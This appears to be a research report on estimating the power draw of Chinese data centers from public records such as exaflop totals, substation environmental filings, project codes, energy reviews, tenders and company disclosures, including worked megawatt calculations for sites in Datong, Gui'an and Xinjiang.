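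Construction began on a much smaller scale. By mid-2022 developers had started seven projects worth a total of 1.976 billion yuan. At the costs per rack in Hohhot and Zhongwei, that would pay for between 10,000 and 27,000 racks. China Telecom did not expect to deliver its first racks until December 2023, the month the city was supposed to reach 150,000. The city could have met that target only if developers had started many more projects within months.

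The number of racks Qingyang had at the deadline is hard to establish. Li and colleagues scored the city's cluster for the end of 2023 but did not give its number of racks, and officials have since switched to reporting computing capacity instead. Hanso found that Qingyang had 50 exaflops at the end of 2024. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that it had more than 100 exaflops by the end of 2025 and that the provincial governor expected over 150 in 2026. These figures are evidence that a lot of equipment arrived, but not of whether the city built its 300,000 racks or how many megawatts it now needs.

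### Why exaflops do not convert

An exaflop is one quintillion calculations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. The power needed to reach an exaflop depends on the chip and on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits allows more calculations per second but lowers precision, which much AI work can tolerate. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场* (Yang Jie, 2026) describes a Huawei system of 1,024 chips that reaches 1 exaflop with 8-bit numbers and 2 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. An official glossary posted by Beijing's city government equates 1 exaflop with half a million ordinary server processors.

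Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the computing industry, announced China's much-quoted national total of 1,882 exaflops at a press conference on April 21, 2026. The total is the country's "intelligent" computing capacity, meaning capacity for AI, at the end of March. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) does not give the number format used for the figure. According to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), the total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops on the stricter standard that researchers use to rank supercomputers.

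The ministry's computing totals are probably for 16-bit performance. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the June 2025 total, 788 exaflops, as 16-bit. A year later the ministry reported 2,185 exaflops and put the growth at 177 percent, which matches the increase from 788, so the two totals probably use the same format. The March 2026 figure falls between them and presumably belongs to the same series.

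Even for a given number format, the estimated power differs about fourfold between two Nvidia chips. Nvidia rates its H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second and 700 watts. It rates the H20, a weaker chip designed for China under US export controls, at 148 trillion and 400 watts. Reaching 1,882 exaflops would take 1.9 million H100s drawing 1.3 gigawatts, or 12.7 million H20s drawing 5.1 gigawatts. If the total were in 8-bit numbers, these results would halve. They exclude the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. By the same method, the chips for Qingyang's 100 exaflops would need between 71 and 270 megawatts, compared with the 750 megawatts of IT power in its plan.

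Li and colleagues publish a ratio of computing speed to power, but it varies too widely to give a reliable conversion. It ranges from 8.3 petaflops per megawatt in Zhongwei to 106 at a small, liquid-cooled AI site in Chongqing. At those ratios, 1,882 exaflops would need either 227 gigawatts or 18. The higher figure is impossible, since Selvaraju and colleagues put all of China's data centers at 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The power figures behind the ratio were also probably calculated from the number of occupied racks, not metered. Dividing Zhongwei's 1,620 petaflops by 8.3 gives 195 megawatts, which is also the total for its occupied racks at 2.5 kilowatts each. The same calculation for Horinger matches just as closely.

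Growth in exaflops is no better a guide to growth in load. Li and colleagues put Horinger New Area's capacity at 2,553 petaflops at the end of 2023. In an article on Hohhot's computing industry, Lian (2026) reports that the city, which includes Horinger, had passed 125,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, 96 percent of it for AI. At the earlier ratio of 9.5 petaflops per megawatt, Hohhot would need 13 gigawatts, far more than it can plausibly have added in two years. Newer chips explain much of the jump, and a change of number format may explain some of the rest. Formats also differ between hubs, so their totals can't be meaningfully added. Hanso's table of progress gives Zhangjiakou's total for 32-bit calculations and Ningxia's for 16-bit.

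### Ulanqab, and sites outside the clusters

The program is more useful for finding places than for measuring them. In Ulanqab, companies including 21Vianet, Huawei and ByteDance have secured about 10 gigawatts of projects, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues reported contracts for more than 5 million standard racks, which would come to 12.5 gigawatts of IT power, roughly in agreement with that figure. Ulanqab would be a good place for an outsider to spend part of a limited budget for satellite images.

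At the end of 2023, Ulanqab's Jining park had only five working data centers, with 38,000 racks and 95 megawatts of IT power, about 1 percent of the 10 gigawatts. Selvaraju and colleagues expect 28 gigawatts of new capacity across China by 2030. If most of the city's projects are still to come, they would account for more than a third of that, so I expect many of them to open late, shrink or never open.

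Officials often count finished and unfinished sites together. Guizhou reports 50 data centers "built or under construction", according to China Daily. Finished data centers can also have many unused racks. Yang and He report that only about a third of the racks in northwestern data centers were in use in 2021, compared with half nationally. Hanso cites a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who blames local governments for building without planning who would use the space. As in Yangzhou, the load at a site with so many unused racks would be far below its electrical capacity.

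The program's totals also don't separate AI from ordinary cloud services. Apple has stored iCloud data in Ulanqab since 2020, and several state banks have backup centers in Horinger. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that AI and other high-performance computing account for 39 percent of China's data-center capacity in 2026. Public figures such as a cluster's total in petaflops can also fail to reveal the sites that matter most to an inspector. In 2024, a data-center executive told China Brief that his firm's subsidiary in one of the hubs was probably training AI models on Nvidia chips that US rules bar from export to China.

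The program discloses much less about computing loads outside its clusters. Its goal of placing 60 percent of new capacity in the hubs leaves up to 40 percent for the rest of the country. Datong, in Shanxi, is outside the hubs, and its computing industry used an average of nearly 700 megawatts in 2025. Xinjiang is also outside them, but the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that runs farms, companies and towns there, had 37 data centers in 2025 and was building ten more, according to Hanso. Remina (2026), writing in a newspaper for China's statistics bureau, describes the region as an extension of the program and reports that new data-center clusters are being built there quickly. Chongqing's 2026 plan for its computing hub supports a computing base in Xinjiang that would serve Chongqing. Some of the capacity that a hub claims could therefore use power more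 than 2,000 kilometers from the hub.

### The state's own register

The Chinese government is building a much better record for its own use. In September 2026, MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing capacity, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). It has also approved 17 regional nodes, which are platforms that connect data centers so that customers can find and use spare capacity.

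Under a national scheme for building these nodes, a company registers its computing resources through a service center, and the node gives each resource an identifier. Another system connects to the company's own software and passes information to the national node, while a monitoring system collects operating data in real time. The scheme is mainly for trading and scheduling computing work, but it requires officials to know what equipment exists and who runs it.

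Beijing's market regulator has drafted a local standard for identifiers with fields for the city, industry, company, data center and type of service, as well as computing capacity, storage, network and power consumption. If a national list used this format, an official could sort data centers by power consumption and find every large computing load on the list in minutes.

The list would still have gaps, because MIIT's action plan for connecting computing resources covers "public" computing, which appears to mean capacity that companies offer to others. MIIT's target for 2026 is to connect the leading companies' public resources, and it does not expect to cover most of the country's public computing until 2028. A company that trains models on its own chips and sells no capacity might never have to register them, although the wider monitoring that MIIT announced in September may include it.

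Outsiders see only aggregate figures, such as the national capacity in exaflops and the overall utilization rate that MIIT publishes. The rate was 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China also had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, but doesn't name them. Ten thousand H100s draw only 7 megawatts, so many of the 52 may be well below the size of a large computing load. The same article mentions plans for sites with 100,000 chips or more. If those chips were H100s, they alone would draw at least 70 megawatts per site, and probably more than 100 with servers and cooling.

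Shanghai publishes far more about individual sites. Its 2023 list gives the owner, address, racks and design power of each proposed data center. In 2026 the city also ordered energy inspections of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, in a notice (*上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*) that included lists of the companies concerned. With a similar list for Ulanqab or Qingyang, an outsider could answer most questions about power there. The 18-megawatt Shanghai projects are much too small to count as large computing loads.

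## Environmental filings for data-center substations

The most detailed public record of a data center's power supply is usually the environmental report form, or short impact assessment, for its dedicated substation. The form has to give the number, size and position of the transformers because they hum, can leak oil and create electric and magnetic fields, but there is no reason for it to describe the servers they power.

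### The duty to file

The 2021 edition of a national catalogue determined which projects needed an environmental assessment when the companies discussed below filed their forms. Power lines and substations made up category 161. Projects of 500 kilovolts or more, and 330-kilovolt projects in sensitive areas, needed a full environmental report. Other projects of at least 100 kilovolts needed only the report form, and smaller ones needed neither.

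Under this threshold, a developer who tried to hide a 300-megawatt load by dividing it among several 110-kilovolt substations would still need a form for each one. The forms would name the developer if it built the substations. If the grid company built them as public substations, the forms would name the grid company instead and might not mention the data center.

Bureaus usually post a form for about five working days after accepting it, and by law they had 30 days to decide. An outsider who checks once a month could easily miss the comment period, although the files often stay online afterwards.

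Under a disclosure guide that the environment ministry issued in 2013, a bureau publishes the full text of a form except for state and trade secrets. The developer has to explain in writing what it removed and why.

### A computing center in Guangling

Volcano Cloud (Datong) Technology (火山云（大同）科技有限公司) is enlarging the second phase of its Taihang computing center in Guangling, a rural county in the old coal city of Datong. *火山云太行算力中心项目二期扩容220kV输变电工程*, a company form dated March 2026, describes the plans for the power supply.

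ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, calls its cloud business Volcano Engine, so it is probably behind the project. The form lists no shareholders, so this is only an inference from the name. An attached page gives the company's registration number, which is the best starting point for tracing its owners.

The form gives the substation's coordinates to a thousandth of an arc-second, a nominal precision of about three centimeters, and lists the position of each of the 85 towers that will carry its lines. The 18-hectare site will have four two-story data halls. The new substation will stand in the northeast of the site, with the substation for the existing second phase just to the north.

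The new substation will have three transformers of 150 MVA each and 72 feeders, the 10-kilovolt circuits that carry power to the data halls. Datong's administrative approval bureau approved the project on September 5, 2025, six months before the date on the form. The substation and lines will cost about 230 million yuan.

The company plans to connect the substation in two stages. First, it will cut into an existing 220-kilovolt line half a kilometer away, which runs from the second-phase substation to the Huquan grid station. This will put both of the company's substations on a single chain between the Huquan and Shizhuang grid stations. Later, a 21.5-kilometer double-circuit line will connect them to Datong East, a planned 500-kilovolt station with two 1,000-MVA transformers. Each substation will get one circuit of the new line, and the company will retire the short link between them.

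The interim arrangement may limit how much power the site can use. If one end of the chain failed, both substations would depend on the line at the other end. After the change, each would have its own line from Datong East as well as its older connection. Datong East was still undergoing its own environmental assessment in March 2026, so anyone estimating when the site could reach full load would need to follow that project too.

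The company entered "none" in the field for the plan that governs the project. It justifies the substation only by the general five-year plans of Shanxi province and Datong, which favor digital industry, so an outsider has no plan to trace the substation back to. Grid planners may still have known about the load, since the form describes Datong East as a planned station for the area. But someone who started with the published plans, as the earlier sections did, could have found the 500-kilovolt station and missed the data center it will supply.

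The form also gives inconsistent construction times: 18 months on its first page, but 24 in the schedule, from April 2026 to March 2028. Both may be too long, judging by the company's previous substation. Datong's environment bureau approved that substation's form on May 7, 2025. About five months later, on October 13, a testing firm measured the electric and magnetic fields around it, and 火山云（大同）科技有限公司 presents the results as those of a substation in normal operation. The electric field was 1,039 volts per meter at the point where the new connection will join the existing line, so the line was live.

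Only five months had passed since the approval. A substation usually takes three to five years, but most of that time comes before or during the environmental filing. The company may also have prepared the site and ordered the transformers early. In this case the form identified the user and the exact location, but it gave an outsider less than six months' notice.

### Turning transformers into megawatts

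The three transformers have a total capacity of 450 MVA. With all three fully loaded at a power factor of 0.95, the substation could deliver about 428 megawatts.

A data center can safely plan to use only the firm capacity, which leaves out one transformer:

- 450 MVA − 150 MVA = 300 MVA of firm capacity
- 300 MVA × 0.95 = 285 megawatts of total load
- 285 megawatts ÷ 1.25 = 228 megawatts of IT power

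The last step assumes a PUE of 1.25.

The form supports using firm capacity. It describes the second-phase substation, which also has three 150-MVA transformers, as having "two in use, one spare". The company doesn't describe the new substation in those words and may run all three transformers at partial load. The limit would be the same, because the other two would still have to carry the full load if one failed.

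Using total capacity instead of firm capacity changes the answer by half, so anyone who quotes a megawatt figure from one of these forms should state which capacity it is based on. The other assumptions matter less. At the minimum power factor of 0.90, the firm load would be 270 megawatts instead of 285. At a PUE of 1.15, the IT power would be 248 megawatts instead of 228.

The number of feeders can't be used as a second way to estimate the load. The switchgear for each feeder can carry 1,250 amperes, or about 22 MVA at 10 kilovolts. Together, the 72 feeders could carry more than 1,500 MVA, over three times what the transformers can supply. Data centers generally run two feeders to the same equipment so that it still has power if one fails, and engineers leave spare capacity on both.

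The actual load may be far below 285 megawatts, because the company will fill the halls gradually and servers seldom draw their rated power. If the new Guangling substation's average load were 29 percent of its total capacity, as at the Yangzhou park, it would supply about 124 megawatts, still just enough for the expansion to count as a large computing load.

The form comes close to including a measured load. The company predicts the noise of the new lines from readings taken at similar lines elsewhere in Shanxi, and it reports the voltage and current on those lines at the time. One of them, in Xinzhou, was carrying about 137 amperes at 134 kilovolts per phase, or 55 MVA across the three phases. For its own second-phase substation, the company reports the fields outside the walls but not the current. With the current, a reader could have calculated what a working data center was drawing on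 October 13, 2025. The published field readings can't replace that figure, because the magnetic field depends on where the cables run as well as on the current.

Together, the two substations have a firm capacity of 600 MVA, or 570 megawatts. That is more than 80 percent of the nearly 700 megawatts that Datong's whole computing industry drew on average in 2025. The site's total could be higher, because the form mentions a completed first phase but doesn't describe a substation for it.

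### A form without coordinates in Yanggao

Yanggao is another county in Datong, and its forms go to the same city environment bureau. *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司, 2026) is a form that a developer there produced in July 2026 for a substation at the third phase of the Zhonglian green big-data base. The cover marks it as the version for public posting. The boxes for the contact person and telephone number contain the word "omitted", and the coordinates have degree, minute and second symbols but no numbers.

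The Guangling form from four months earlier included all of this, even the contact's mobile number. The Yanggao form gives no reason for the deletions. The bureau may have changed its practice, or the Yanggao developer may have been more careful. Two cases are too few to show that Datong has begun to hide its data centers.

Removing the coordinates protects very little. The form still gives the county, the town and the name of the base, and anyone with a satellite map could find a site of that size. This site will also be easier to check from above than the one in Guangling, because its transformers will stand outdoors. Guangling's will be inside a building, where they can't be counted in satellite images.

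The errors in the form are a bigger problem for an outsider than the deletions. The project table lists three 180-MVA transformers, with space for a fourth, but the equipment description and the sections on noise and oil leaks give their rating as 150 MVA each. The firm load would be 342 megawatts with 180-MVA transformers and 285 megawatts with 150-MVA ones. The 57-megawatt difference is more than half the threshold for a large computing load.

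The larger figure is more likely to be correct. 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司 gives it in both the project table and the main description of the works. Much of the rest of the filing is evidently left over from other projects. One passage places the substation inside a 500-kilovolt station called Dingya, another refers to Xinrong, a different district of Datong, and the noise section names a substation called Guoyuan. The equipment description that gives 150 MVA also lists output voltages of 115 and 37 kilovolts, which can't be right for a substation that supplies 10-kilovolt feeders.

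Transformer designs differ too much for the weight of the oil to show a unit's capacity. The 100-MVA transformers at one of Huawei's sites in Guizhou hold up to 46 tonnes, while the Guangling form gives about 40 tonnes for a 150-MVA unit. The Yanggao form's figure of 55 tonnes per transformer is therefore not enough to show that Yanggao's transformers are larger than Guangling's.

The Yanggao developer also entered "none" in the field for a governing plan, but explained that officials had reduced the local industrial park from 26 square kilometers to 8.62, leaving the project outside its boundary. An outsider searching the park's current plan would therefore not find the project, even though other parts of the form still place it in the park.

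Construction is supposed to take six months. The substation will start with 72 feeders, the same number as Guangling, and have 96 when complete.

### Huawei's substations in Gui'an

The forms from Gui'an, in Guizhou, contain more context. Huawei Cloud is building two substations there to the same design, about 8 kilometers apart. The first serves a plot called A4, and its form is *贵安华为云数据中心高端园A4 地块 220kV 变电站工程* (李, 蒋 and colleagues, 2024). The second serves the AZ3 site at Machang, where the grid company opened its new 500-kilovolt station in March 2026. Its form is by the 贵州省水利水电勘测设计研究院, a water and power design institute in Guizhou whose staff also wrote the first form.

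The table converts the transformers in all four forms to megawatts at a power factor of 0.95.

| Substation | Date of form | First transformers | Total capacity | Firm capacity | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei A4, Gui'an | March 2024 | 3 × 100 MVA | 285 MW | 190 MW | 8 × 100 MVA; 665 MW firm |
| Huawei AZ3, Gui'an | 2025 | 3 × 100 MVA | 285 MW | 190 MW | 8 × 100 MVA; 665 MW firm |
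| Taihang expansion, Guangling | March 2026 | 3 × 150 MVA | 428 MW | 285 MW | No further transformers listed |
| Zhonglian base, Yanggao | July 2026 | 3 × 180 MVA | 513 MW | 342 MW | 4 × 180 MVA; 513 MW firm |

Huawei's final design for each site is a building with room for eight transformers. The company will install three first and add the others as it needs them. An expert who reviewed the A4 form said it should cover only the first three. 李 and colleagues replied that the environment authority's radiation office had agreed to an assessment of all eight. The AZ3 form also covers eight.

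Huawei could therefore probably raise the firm capacity of each substation from 190 to 665 megawatts without filing another form. The two sites would then have 1,330 megawatts between them, three times the average load of Gui'an's entire information sector in the first half of 2026. An outsider who relied on new filings to detect growth could miss all of this expansion. A reader could also overestimate the present capacity by taking it from the final design, which includes transformers Huawei hadn't yet bought.

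In Gui'an, the reviewers' comments and the replies to them are attached to the form, and the replies contain details about the grid that an outsider would be unlikely to find elsewhere. When one reviewer asked for the grid company's assessment of the AZ3 design, the 贵州省水利水电勘测设计研究院 answered that the provincial grid company was reorganizing its review process and had not assessed any such designs since February 2025, but had already approved the plan for connecting the substation. The A4 form lists the grid company's opinion on the substation's design among its attachments.

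Another reply shows that Huawei is paying for the AZ3 substation, which will supply only Huawei's projects. This makes the conversion to megawatts more reliable than it would be for a public substation, whose transformers might also feed factories or homes.

Unlike the Datong developers, Huawei's consultants could name governing plans, including those for the industrial parks around both sites. They also gave the substations' exact coordinates. In the A4 form they included the contact's name but masked part of the telephone number, and in the AZ3 form they left both boxes empty. Before submitting the A4 form, the institute had to sign a statement that it contained no state secrets. In 2024, a form could evidently include exact coordinates and transformer sizes and still meet that requirement.

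These forms have mistakes too. The AZ3 form places the substation in the northwest corner of the site in one passage and on the northeast side in another. Reviewers found errors in the noise calculations and oil volumes, and one gave the draft 70 points out of 100. These errors don't affect the transformer figures, which are the same throughout the AZ3 form's project description and equipment list.

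### Looking for AI in the forms

An agreement on AI would treat a cluster that trains large models very differently from a bank's backup center, but the two could have identical substations. The forms contain a few weak clues about which kind of facility a substation serves.

The consultants for the AZ3 site found no substation in Guizhou similar enough to the final design for comparison, so they had to use one at a power plant in another province. Few ordinary data centers need as much power as a substation of that size can supply, but a large cloud region might, and Huawei describes the site as a cloud data center.

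Power per square meter is a better test, because AI servers use far more power per rack. Guangling's 228 megawatts of IT power would supply about 91,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. If the two-story halls covered half the site, each rack would have two square meters of floor. A rack takes up about 0.7 square meters and needs aisles in front and behind, and the halls also have to hold batteries and backup generators. The company must be planning for racks that use more power than the official standard.

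Guangling is not necessarily an AI site. At the same power per rack as Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, it would need only about 19,000 racks and have more than nine square meters for each, so a modern cloud data center would fit easily.

Huawei registered about 240,000 square meters of floor space for the first phase of the AZ3 site, a project with four data halls. At the site's design PUE of 1.15, the first three transformers would supply about 66,000 standard racks, or one for every 3.6 square meters. All eight would supply about 231,000, or roughly one per square meter, which is physically impossible. Either Huawei expects later racks to draw much more power, which would point toward AI, or the extra transformers are for the second phase it plans to build next door, which would not.

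The design PUE is well below the average of 1.30 that Gui'an's information park reported for 2023. The low figure may be a sign of liquid cooling, which the densest AI servers need, but Gui'an's cool air would also help explain it.

火山云（大同）科技有限公司 describes its business only as data processing and information technology. The most direct hint of AI in the Guangling form comes from the county's natural resources bureau, which warns the company in a letter about the power line's route not to interfere with the plan for a "green intelligent-computing industrial park". The letter doesn't place the Taihang center inside that park, so the park's name shows what the county wants to attract, but not necessarily what the company will install.

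None of the four forms identifies the chips, so Guangling's form would be the same whatever servers the site held. If chips used half of its 228 megawatts of IT power, the site could reach about 161 exaflops at 16-bit precision with Nvidia's H100s, but only 42 with H20s. With ordinary cloud servers, it might have almost no AI capacity.

The forms don't identify tenants either. The statement that only Huawei's projects will use the AZ3 substation rules out a neighboring company sharing the transformers, but not a customer renting Huawei's computers to train a model. In Yanggao, the name of the base suggests a link to Zhonglian Data, which was also building in the Yangzhou park. If Zhonglian Data leases the halls to others, as data-center developers often do, the substation's form will name the developer but not the company that runs the servers.

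## Investment approvals, energy reviews and tenders

Unlike the substation forms, investment approvals and tenders sometimes identify the chips a data center will use. In July 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to report that Chinese companies were planning 39 data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The energy-conservation review lists a site's expected yearly electricity use, which is a better measure of its size, but outsiders can seldom read the review.

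| Record | Who produces it | What outsiders can usually read | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment filing | The company, before construction | Project name, owner, place, code | National investment platform and its local branches | No fixed end; cancelled projects should stay searchable |
| Energy-conservation review | The company writes a report and officials decide | Sometimes the decision, or a list of projects | Local government websites | No period in Inner Mongolia's rules |
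| Tender | The buyer | The notice and the winner | Grid companies' purchasing sites; public tender platforms | At least three days for the proposed winner |
| Company disclosure | A listed company or its advisers | The full document, often with customers' names removed | Stock exchange websites; financial newspapers | Usually years |

### What a project code contains

A company has to get a code for its project before it completes any other official step. The national rules on project codes, *固定资产投资项目代码管理规范* (2020), set out the format: four digits for the year and month, six for the county or district, two for the ministry concerned, two for the type of project, five random digits and a check digit.

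The Southern Energy Big Data Center is in Machang, in the Gui'an New Area, where Huawei is building its AZ3 substation. PowerChina's Guiyang design institute (2025) gives the data center's project code, 2209-520555-04-04-758264, in a review of its soil-conservation plan. The first ten digits show that the company filed the project in Gui'an in September 2022. The first 04 stands for the development and reform system, and the second for an information-technology project. A search limited to construction projects, which are type 01, would miss this data center.

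The review also gives the owner's registration number and the site's coordinates, and it shows that old filings can become outdated. A year after the filing, the owner prepared a new design that changed the first phase so much that the approved soil plan no longer fitted it. The State Council's regulation on company investment requires a company to report such a major change to the filing authority, so the entry on the platform may describe a different project from the one officials first recorded.

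Because the code must appear on a project's inspection records, penalties and tenders as well as its approvals, an outsider can use it to connect documents that list the owner under different company names. A reader can also scan an image that comes with the code to see the project's name and current status. The seven statuses include approved, under construction, completed and abnormal. A project becomes abnormal if, for example, its owner has reported no construction within two years of approval. If officials cancel a project, the platform marks the code invalid but keeps the information.

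Secret projects also have codes, but with type numbers 11 to 15 instead of 01 to 05. The local authority generates these codes on a secure network. If one appeared on a tender notice, it would be good evidence that officials had classified the project.

### Energy reviews since the 2025 revision

The NDRC rewrote the national rules on energy-conservation reviews in 2025, effective September 1. The main change is that officials now assess some projects' carbon emissions as well as their energy use, according to UNEP's summary of the measures, *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*. LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025) describes the review decision as a basis for accepting the finished project and managing its operation.

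Each province writes its own version of the national measures. Inner Mongolia's took effect on the same day as the national ones, and Beijing's planning commission (北京市发展改革委) published a 35-article draft for comment. Xinjiang was still consulting on its version in July 2026. Its draft defines the start of construction as the first excavation or concrete for the permanent works. Leveling the ground, building temporary roads and connecting water and electricity all come before that point, so electrical work on a site doesn't show that the project has passed its review.

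An outsider would find answers to most questions about power in the company's energy report. Inner Mongolia's rules require the report to cover yearly consumption, the renewable share, how the supply will be secured and which equipment will use the energy. Simpler documents can also include yearly consumption. In 2022 the city of Xuancheng, in Anhui province, posted an energy commitment for a new archive building that was expected to use 2.0024 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 229 kilowatts. A data center that used a thousand times as much, about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, would draw about 228 megawatts on average.

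Many documents give energy use only in tonnes of standard coal, which is easier to get wrong because officials convert electricity into coal at two different rates. Xuancheng's commitment uses the lower rate, about 0.123 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, while the higher is about 0.3. If a decision put a data center's energy use at 250,000 tonnes a year, the average load would be 232 megawatts at the lower rate and 95 at the higher. A reader who doesn't know which rate the officials used can't tell whether this is a large computing load.

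At the higher rate, a steady load of about 190 megawatts reaches the NDRC's threshold of 500,000 tonnes. If the NDRC counts data centers among its key sectors, a search of the regional government's decisions could miss every site above that size.

An outsider who obtained the energy review decision would have a rough ceiling on the site's consumption. In Inner Mongolia, officials can order a company to make corrections if its energy use exceeds the approved amount by more than 10 percent. The company must apply again if it changes the project's scale or main energy-using equipment, and it may not split a project to avoid review. Approval lapses after two years if construction hasn't begun.

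Officials in Inner Mongolia enter every approved project in a regional database and regularly collect the actual energy use of those in operation. The database is much more useful to them than the individual decisions because they could use it to compare a data center's approved and actual consumption in a few minutes. The rules call for the process and results of reviews to be searchable on the investment platform, but don't require anyone to publish the energy report or the text of the decision.

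### The energy quotas that Shanghai published

In 2021, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization published a list of new data centers whose energy use the city would support. Each entry gives the applicant, the project, the address, the number of racks and their total design power. The document is a list of quotas, not a full energy-conservation review.

The first five projects on the list, from five different companies, each have 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts. Running at full power all year, each project's racks would use 158 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. Five companies are unlikely to have needed exactly the same amount of power, so I suspect 18 megawatts was the size of the quota on offer and applicants designed their projects, or at least their applications, to fit it.

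The same numbers and one of the same projects appear in the city's 2023 list. In 2021 a company called Lingang Computing received support for the first phase of its public cloud computing center. The 2023 list includes "phase 1.2" of the center, again with 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts. If the second entry is an addition, the first phase has grown to 36 megawatts, which an outsider would see only by reading the two lists together. A developer could build a large computing load in six pieces the same way.

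The Shanghai commission's 2023 list also includes a project in Minhang district whose name contains that of GDS, one of China's biggest data-center operators, but the applicant company has a different name. Large operators commonly set up a separate company for each site, so searching only the applicants for the parent's name would have missed this project.

### What tenders add

A tender for servers has to describe what the bidder must supply, so it is the public document most likely to identify a data center's chips. State-owned buyers, including the grid companies, have to hold tenders for large purchases, and State Grid posts its notices on its own purchasing site. Private companies spending their own money can normally buy servers without public notice, so tenders reveal much more about data centers with state owners or state funding.

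Buyers must post the name of the proposed winner for at least three days. Some notices stay online for years, but outsiders can't count on that, so it is worth saving copies. The timing of a tender also limits its usefulness. A grid company buys transformers while the substation is still under construction, but a developer may not order servers until the halls are nearly finished. A server tender is therefore better for finding out what kind of data center a known site is than for spotting a new site early.

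### Megawatts in company disclosures

Data-center companies often publish the power capacity they want customers or investors to know about. VNET, formerly 21Vianet, which is listed in New York, reports the capacity it leases to large customers in megawatts. A representative of the state builder CCCC told Huanqiu that the company's data center in Zhongwei would have more than 140 megawatts of IT capacity and a PUE below 1.2. If 140 megawatts of servers ran at full power, the site would draw up to 168 megawatts, more than half the 313.5 megawatts that Zhongwei's whole cloud industry has reached.

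CNISP Group, an operator with several sites around Beijing, gives a design figure for each location:

| Location | Designed IT power | Floor area | Power per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyun, Beijing | 13.01 MW | 17,700 m² | 735 W |
| Fangshan, Beijing | 60 MW | 63,250 m² | 949 W |
| Zhangjiakou, two parks | 410 MW | 510,000 m² | 804 W |

At least one of the Zhangjiakou parks must have 205 megawatts or more, enough to be a large computing load even before cooling. The company plans 38,000 cabinets in Zhangjiakou at nearly 11 kilowatts each, more than four times the official standard rack. CNISP is probably the English name of Zhonglian Data, whose Fangshan computing park was on the list of energy inspections that Beijing's Development and Reform Commission published without any energy figures. If so, the company's marketing includes the megawatt figures that the government left out.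 But these are design figures, and the page doesn't show how much of the capacity is in use.

Disclosures to stock exchanges are more reliable on contracts and money, because investors and regulators can challenge them. A June 2026 disclosure in 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, describes the Zhong'en Cloud data center, also in Fangshan. A single customer, which the company calls "internet customer A", reserved the whole site under a contract that runs from January 2021 to the end of 2030. An inspector who wanted to know who ran the servers would learn that the site had only one tenant, but not the tenant's name.

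The contract price lets us estimate a data center's power from its rent. The customer pays 271.70 yuan a month, before tax, for each "A", which is presumably an ampere. At the usual 220 volts, every 100 million yuan of yearly rent would pay for just under 7 megawatts. Our cluster, with 240 megawatts of IT power, would bring in about 3.6 billion yuan a year at that rate, which should be visible in a listed company's accounts. Prices in the west may be much lower than in Beijing, and a company that uses its own data center pays no rent, so the method works only for leased sites where the price is known.

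Takeovers can reveal further details. When Range Intelligent, another listed operator, applied to buy assets with convertible bonds, the Shenzhen exchange asked whether the target business complied with the law. Range Intelligent's financial adviser, China International Capital Corporation (2026), filed a reply in June 2026. Companies often answer such questions by listing each site's permits, which can include energy-conservation reviews that no government office has posted.

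### Bloomberg's search in Xinjiang and Qinghai

Bloomberg's investigation is the best test so far of what outsiders can find in these records. Its article opens with a reference to "some three dozen data centers" in China's western deserts, as quoted by skybrian in *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions*. The Decoder puts the number of sites at 39 and identifies the chips as Nvidia's H100 and H200. Most were meant for a single compound in Xinjiang, which could be used to train large language models. US rules barred exporting these chips to China at the time.

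The largest site is in Yiwu county, in the Gobi Desert of eastern Xinjiang. English-language searches can confuse it with Yiwu, the trading city near Shanghai, because the names are spelled the same. Bloomberg's reporters went to the county and confirmed that a data center was under construction outside the county town, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Bloomberg published its findings within about nine months of the approvals, which dated from the last quarter of 2024.

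About 80,500 of the chips were for Yiwu, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Each chip's share of the server, network and storage roughly doubles the H100's own 700 watts to 1.4 kilowatts:

- 80,500 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = 113 megawatts of IT power
- 113 megawatts × a PUE of 1.2 = about 135 megawatts in total
- 135 megawatts ÷ a power factor of 0.95 = about 142 MVA of transformer capacity

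Yiwu would be a large computing load. Its chips could perform about 80 exaflops at 16-bit precision, a tenth of the national total the government reported in June 2025.

The other 38 sites are much smaller. They would average 908 chips and 1.3 megawatts of IT power each, for a total of about 34,500 chips. One of the larger ones belongs to Nyocor, an energy company that planned to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, or 5,000 chips using about 7 megawatts. Its first phase was for 250 servers, or under 3 megawatts. Sites this small would have been unlikely to turn up in a search of grid plans or substation filings, but Bloomberg could find them because the documents listed chips.

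The main limit of this method is that a site could get onto Bloomberg's list only if someone had named the chips in an approval, a tender or a company filing. The regulation on investment filings requires a project's scale and contents but not its chip model, so a developer who wrote "servers" instead of "H100" would have met the requirement. We don't know how many data centers in the region did so. The 39 sites are evidence that some companies were remarkably open about buying restricted chips, but they can't be used to estimate how many sites a similar search would miss.

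### Reasons to doubt the chip numbers

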